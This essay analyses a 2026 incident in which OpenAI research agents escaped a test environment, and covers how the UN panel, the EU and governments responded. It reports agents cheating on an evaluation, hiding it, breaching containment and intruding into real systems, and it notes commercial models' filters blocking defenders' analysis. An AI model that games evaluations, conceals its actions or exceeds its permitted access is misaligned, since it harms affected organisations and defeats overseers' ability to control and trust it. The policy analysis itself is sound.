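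On 4 August, the institute disclosed a similar problem in its own test environment. That disclosure is the only action in the table that didn't depend mainly on a company's account, because the institute had run the tests itself. But governments could learn nothing from its records about what had happened at OpenAI.

The American centre was less visible and has published no known report on the breaches, though its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out two days after OpenAI's first post. The lack of a report is unsurprising because the centre's public reports were reportedly paused in June. It may have advised the government privately.

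The White House's voluntary review might not have caught the problem even if it had been running in July, because the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. A national cyber agency that hasn't done this could lose days while responding to an attack.

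### How the UN panel wrote its brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may issue a thematic brief whenever it thinks one necessary. According to the United Nations, it can also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The panel has no power to obtain evidence, so its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and existing research. METR is independent of OpenAI but was working with the company under agreed terms.

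The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The main finding appears in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its press release. Researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control, and all three were present that summer:

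1. The agents had a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicted with what people wanted. They cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it.
2. They were capable enough to pursue that goal.
3. Their surroundings allowed them to.

The panel is most concerned about the first condition, because OpenAI can fix the third by securing its test environment and the second will become more common as models improve. The panel says current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, a more capable agent might understand future safeguards and plan around them.

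About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the UN panel examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That scale makes it hard to dismiss the episode as one faulty run.

The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it warns readers not to take that uncertainty as reassurance. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, through methods such as incident reports and independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations. It also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports across borders.

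Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right, because the agents broke into real systems from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing that the safeguards were off, but their absence still makes the incident stronger evidence about how developers test their models than about the products their customers use.

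### Why the panel released it unedited

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what changed.

The brief took 62 days, which is fast for an international panel. At the latest rate METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can finish would grow by about half in that time, so the brief was still reasonably current. With another month of editing, the panel would have missed the week when the most heads of government were in one place.

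The haste shows in small mistakes. The press release repeats a sentence within one quotation, and the panel's website gives the brief two slightly different titles. These are harmless, but the panel's earlier preliminary report had errors in its figures, and a government might act on an unedited text before anyone corrects it.

It is harder to show that the brief changed anything. On the day it came out, the leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries published a call for tighter control of AI that already mentioned systems escaping their tests. They must have agreed on the text beforehand, so the breaches and the publicity around them probably influenced the leaders more than the panel did.

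On 23 September Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He was entitled to give his opinion, but two days earlier he had helped to present a brief that carefully avoided recommendations. A government that opposes licensing could easily conclude that the panel was building support for it.

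### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

The sharpest criticism came from researchers who blame the company rather than misalignment. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, because the company gave its agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route.

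They also object to the panel's choice of case. They argue that by starting with AI agents and "loss of control", the panel made an ordinary failure of secure design and supervision look like a new kind of problem that needs new technical answers. That moves attention away from the people who built the system and their incentives to cut corners.

Tucker and colleagues cite the panel's language as part of their evidence. In one passage, the panel suggests that agents "willingly" risked their own reward to benefit the group. The critics reply that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, given its training data and its input, and doesn't reveal a motive. The panel notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics think it doesn't always keep to this.

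They want companies to be liable for the damage they cause. Having to pay would give companies a reason to be careful, and a court wouldn't need to settle whether AI might one day escape human control. The panel also discusses civil liability, but warns that it raises hard questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover.

The critics are right that a sentence with an agent as its subject can hide a manager's decision, but they overstate how far the panel excuses companies. In its press release, the panel calls overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. The same note on language says that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access.

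The two explanations are also compatible. Tucker and colleagues describe agents that take harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal, which is roughly what the panel means by misalignment. A court would need that technical knowledge to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. If training regularly produces agents that look for ways around their limits, a careful company should expect an escape attempt and prepare for it.

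Where the two sides disagree, the better approach depends on the size of the harm. Liability works well for damage like Hugging Face's, which a large company can pay for. It works much less well for the catastrophes that worry the panel, because compensation comes afterwards and the bill could bankrupt the company. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely will reasonably prefer the critics' approach. Bot Mutiny already lists a Hugging Face lawsuit in its tracker of OpenAI incidents, so a judge may consider some of these questions before any regulator does.

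### The EU panel and the Commission's questions

On 9 October the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting with commissioner Henna Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

The panel didn't publish a finding, but its members contributed to the Commission's questions. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices.

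The Commission didn't say in its account when it sent the requests. Inside IT reported the demand in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) on the morning of Monday 12 October, and the panel had met the previous Friday. Officials therefore probably either drafted most of the questions before the panel met or added the panel's questions later.

These requests carry more weight than anything else in the table because a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. According to the Euronews report, the AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. Less than three weeks earlier, the UN panel had based a public finding largely on what companies had chosen to disclose. The two bodies may have seen different documents, but the Office's judgement is a good reason to treat the UN brief as provisional.

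Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the breaches, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption for testing before release may apply, since these agents escaped from a test. The intrusion ended 20 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, which probably also explains part of the delay. The Commission can answer that a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and that its questions cover the companies' current safety practices as well as past events. It would have more trouble applying the Act to the research prototype, which OpenAI never planned to put on any market.

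The Commission has so far only asked for information, although some reports described the requests as an investigation. It may open a case later. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, Europe's strongest powers don't apply to a model until its developer releases it, so they didn't cover the most serious incident of the year, which happened before release.

### Three proposals for international cooperation

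Politicians put forward three plans between September and December, without waiting for the Commission's answers. The plans differ in what they would create and who supports them.

| Proposal | Functions | Backers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | An international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | 20 countries and the European Commission at first publication | Open for signature, with no institution yet |
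| Paris declaration, 9 November | A common framework for testing and risk management, with shared tools and published results | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society organisations at signing | Signed and open to new supporters |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Oversight of AI safety, with few public details | Canada's prime minister and AI minister | Not established |

The Finnish and Norwegian call is the most ambitious, though its wording is cautious. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members only to "explore" a new institution. It also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

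Verification would have been the most useful of the institution's three functions in July. An inspector who could check a developer's test environment might have found its weaknesses before the agents did. Standards would help only if somebody checked that companies followed them. The power to convene states would have brought governments together after the damage. But verification is the hardest function to establish, because the countries where frontier developers work would have to let inspectors in.

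The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the frontier AI control call a day after the Dutch government published it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Virkkunen later repeated the call's phrase that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" when she announced the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU may be able to enforce some of the call's aims without waiting for a new institution.

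Fewer governments signed the Paris declaration, but companies signed it too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed, along with Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list that day. Of the six countries that signed, only France had not been on the September list.

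The signatories agreed to build common standards and methods for testing frontier models, especially for misuse and loss of control. They promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a single format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. The existing network of testing institutes would help make results comparable. The plan is modest, but governments could begin it without a treaty or a new organisation.

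They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In the EU, this adds little to what the law already requires. In the United States, the federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so a company could keep the promise without doing much. The declaration lists the Security Council meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian call among the efforts it builds on, but not the UN panel's brief.

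Canada's proposal is the vaguest. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates the world's financial regulators and issues standards, but it can't force countries to adopt them. If Carney has something similar in mind, governments may accept it more readily than a body with inspectors, but they may also find it easier to ignore.

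Canada's enthusiasm seems to have grown. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, AI minister Evan Solomon suggested that it wasn't. On 3 December he said that governments urgently needed to set up a board, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026). The board was still only an idea then, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure.

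### The American and Chinese positions

On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and his government argues that international regulation would hold back innovation, according to Uuk.

The innovation argument is a serious objection to licences or compulsory inspections, which could delay a product by months, but a poor one to sharing incident reports, which takes a company little effort and could also protect American firms such as Hugging Face. Virkkunen replies that rules build the trust that innovation depends on. That is plausible for banks and hospitals deciding whether to buy AI, but it would be hard to prove for the industry as a whole.

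Uuk reported that, by late November, officials in Brussels were looking for a global deal after the American midterm elections. The new House may pass different bills, but the president conducts foreign policy, and the election results don't require Trump to change his mind about an international body.

China's reasons for staying out are less clear. It supported the creation of the UN panel, so it doesn't reject all international work on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate global organisation for AI cooperation, which China hoped to base in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China may have seen the call, which two Nordic governments drafted and Brussels backed, as a rival to its own plan. This is an inference from China's earlier position, and China might have objected to verification anyway.

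Britain, which didn't sign the September call either, wants to use its G20 presidency to broker an agreement. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives Andy Burnham an advantage over the organisers in Helsinki, Oslo and Paris. It also means he will need Trump's consent for any text that all members adopt.
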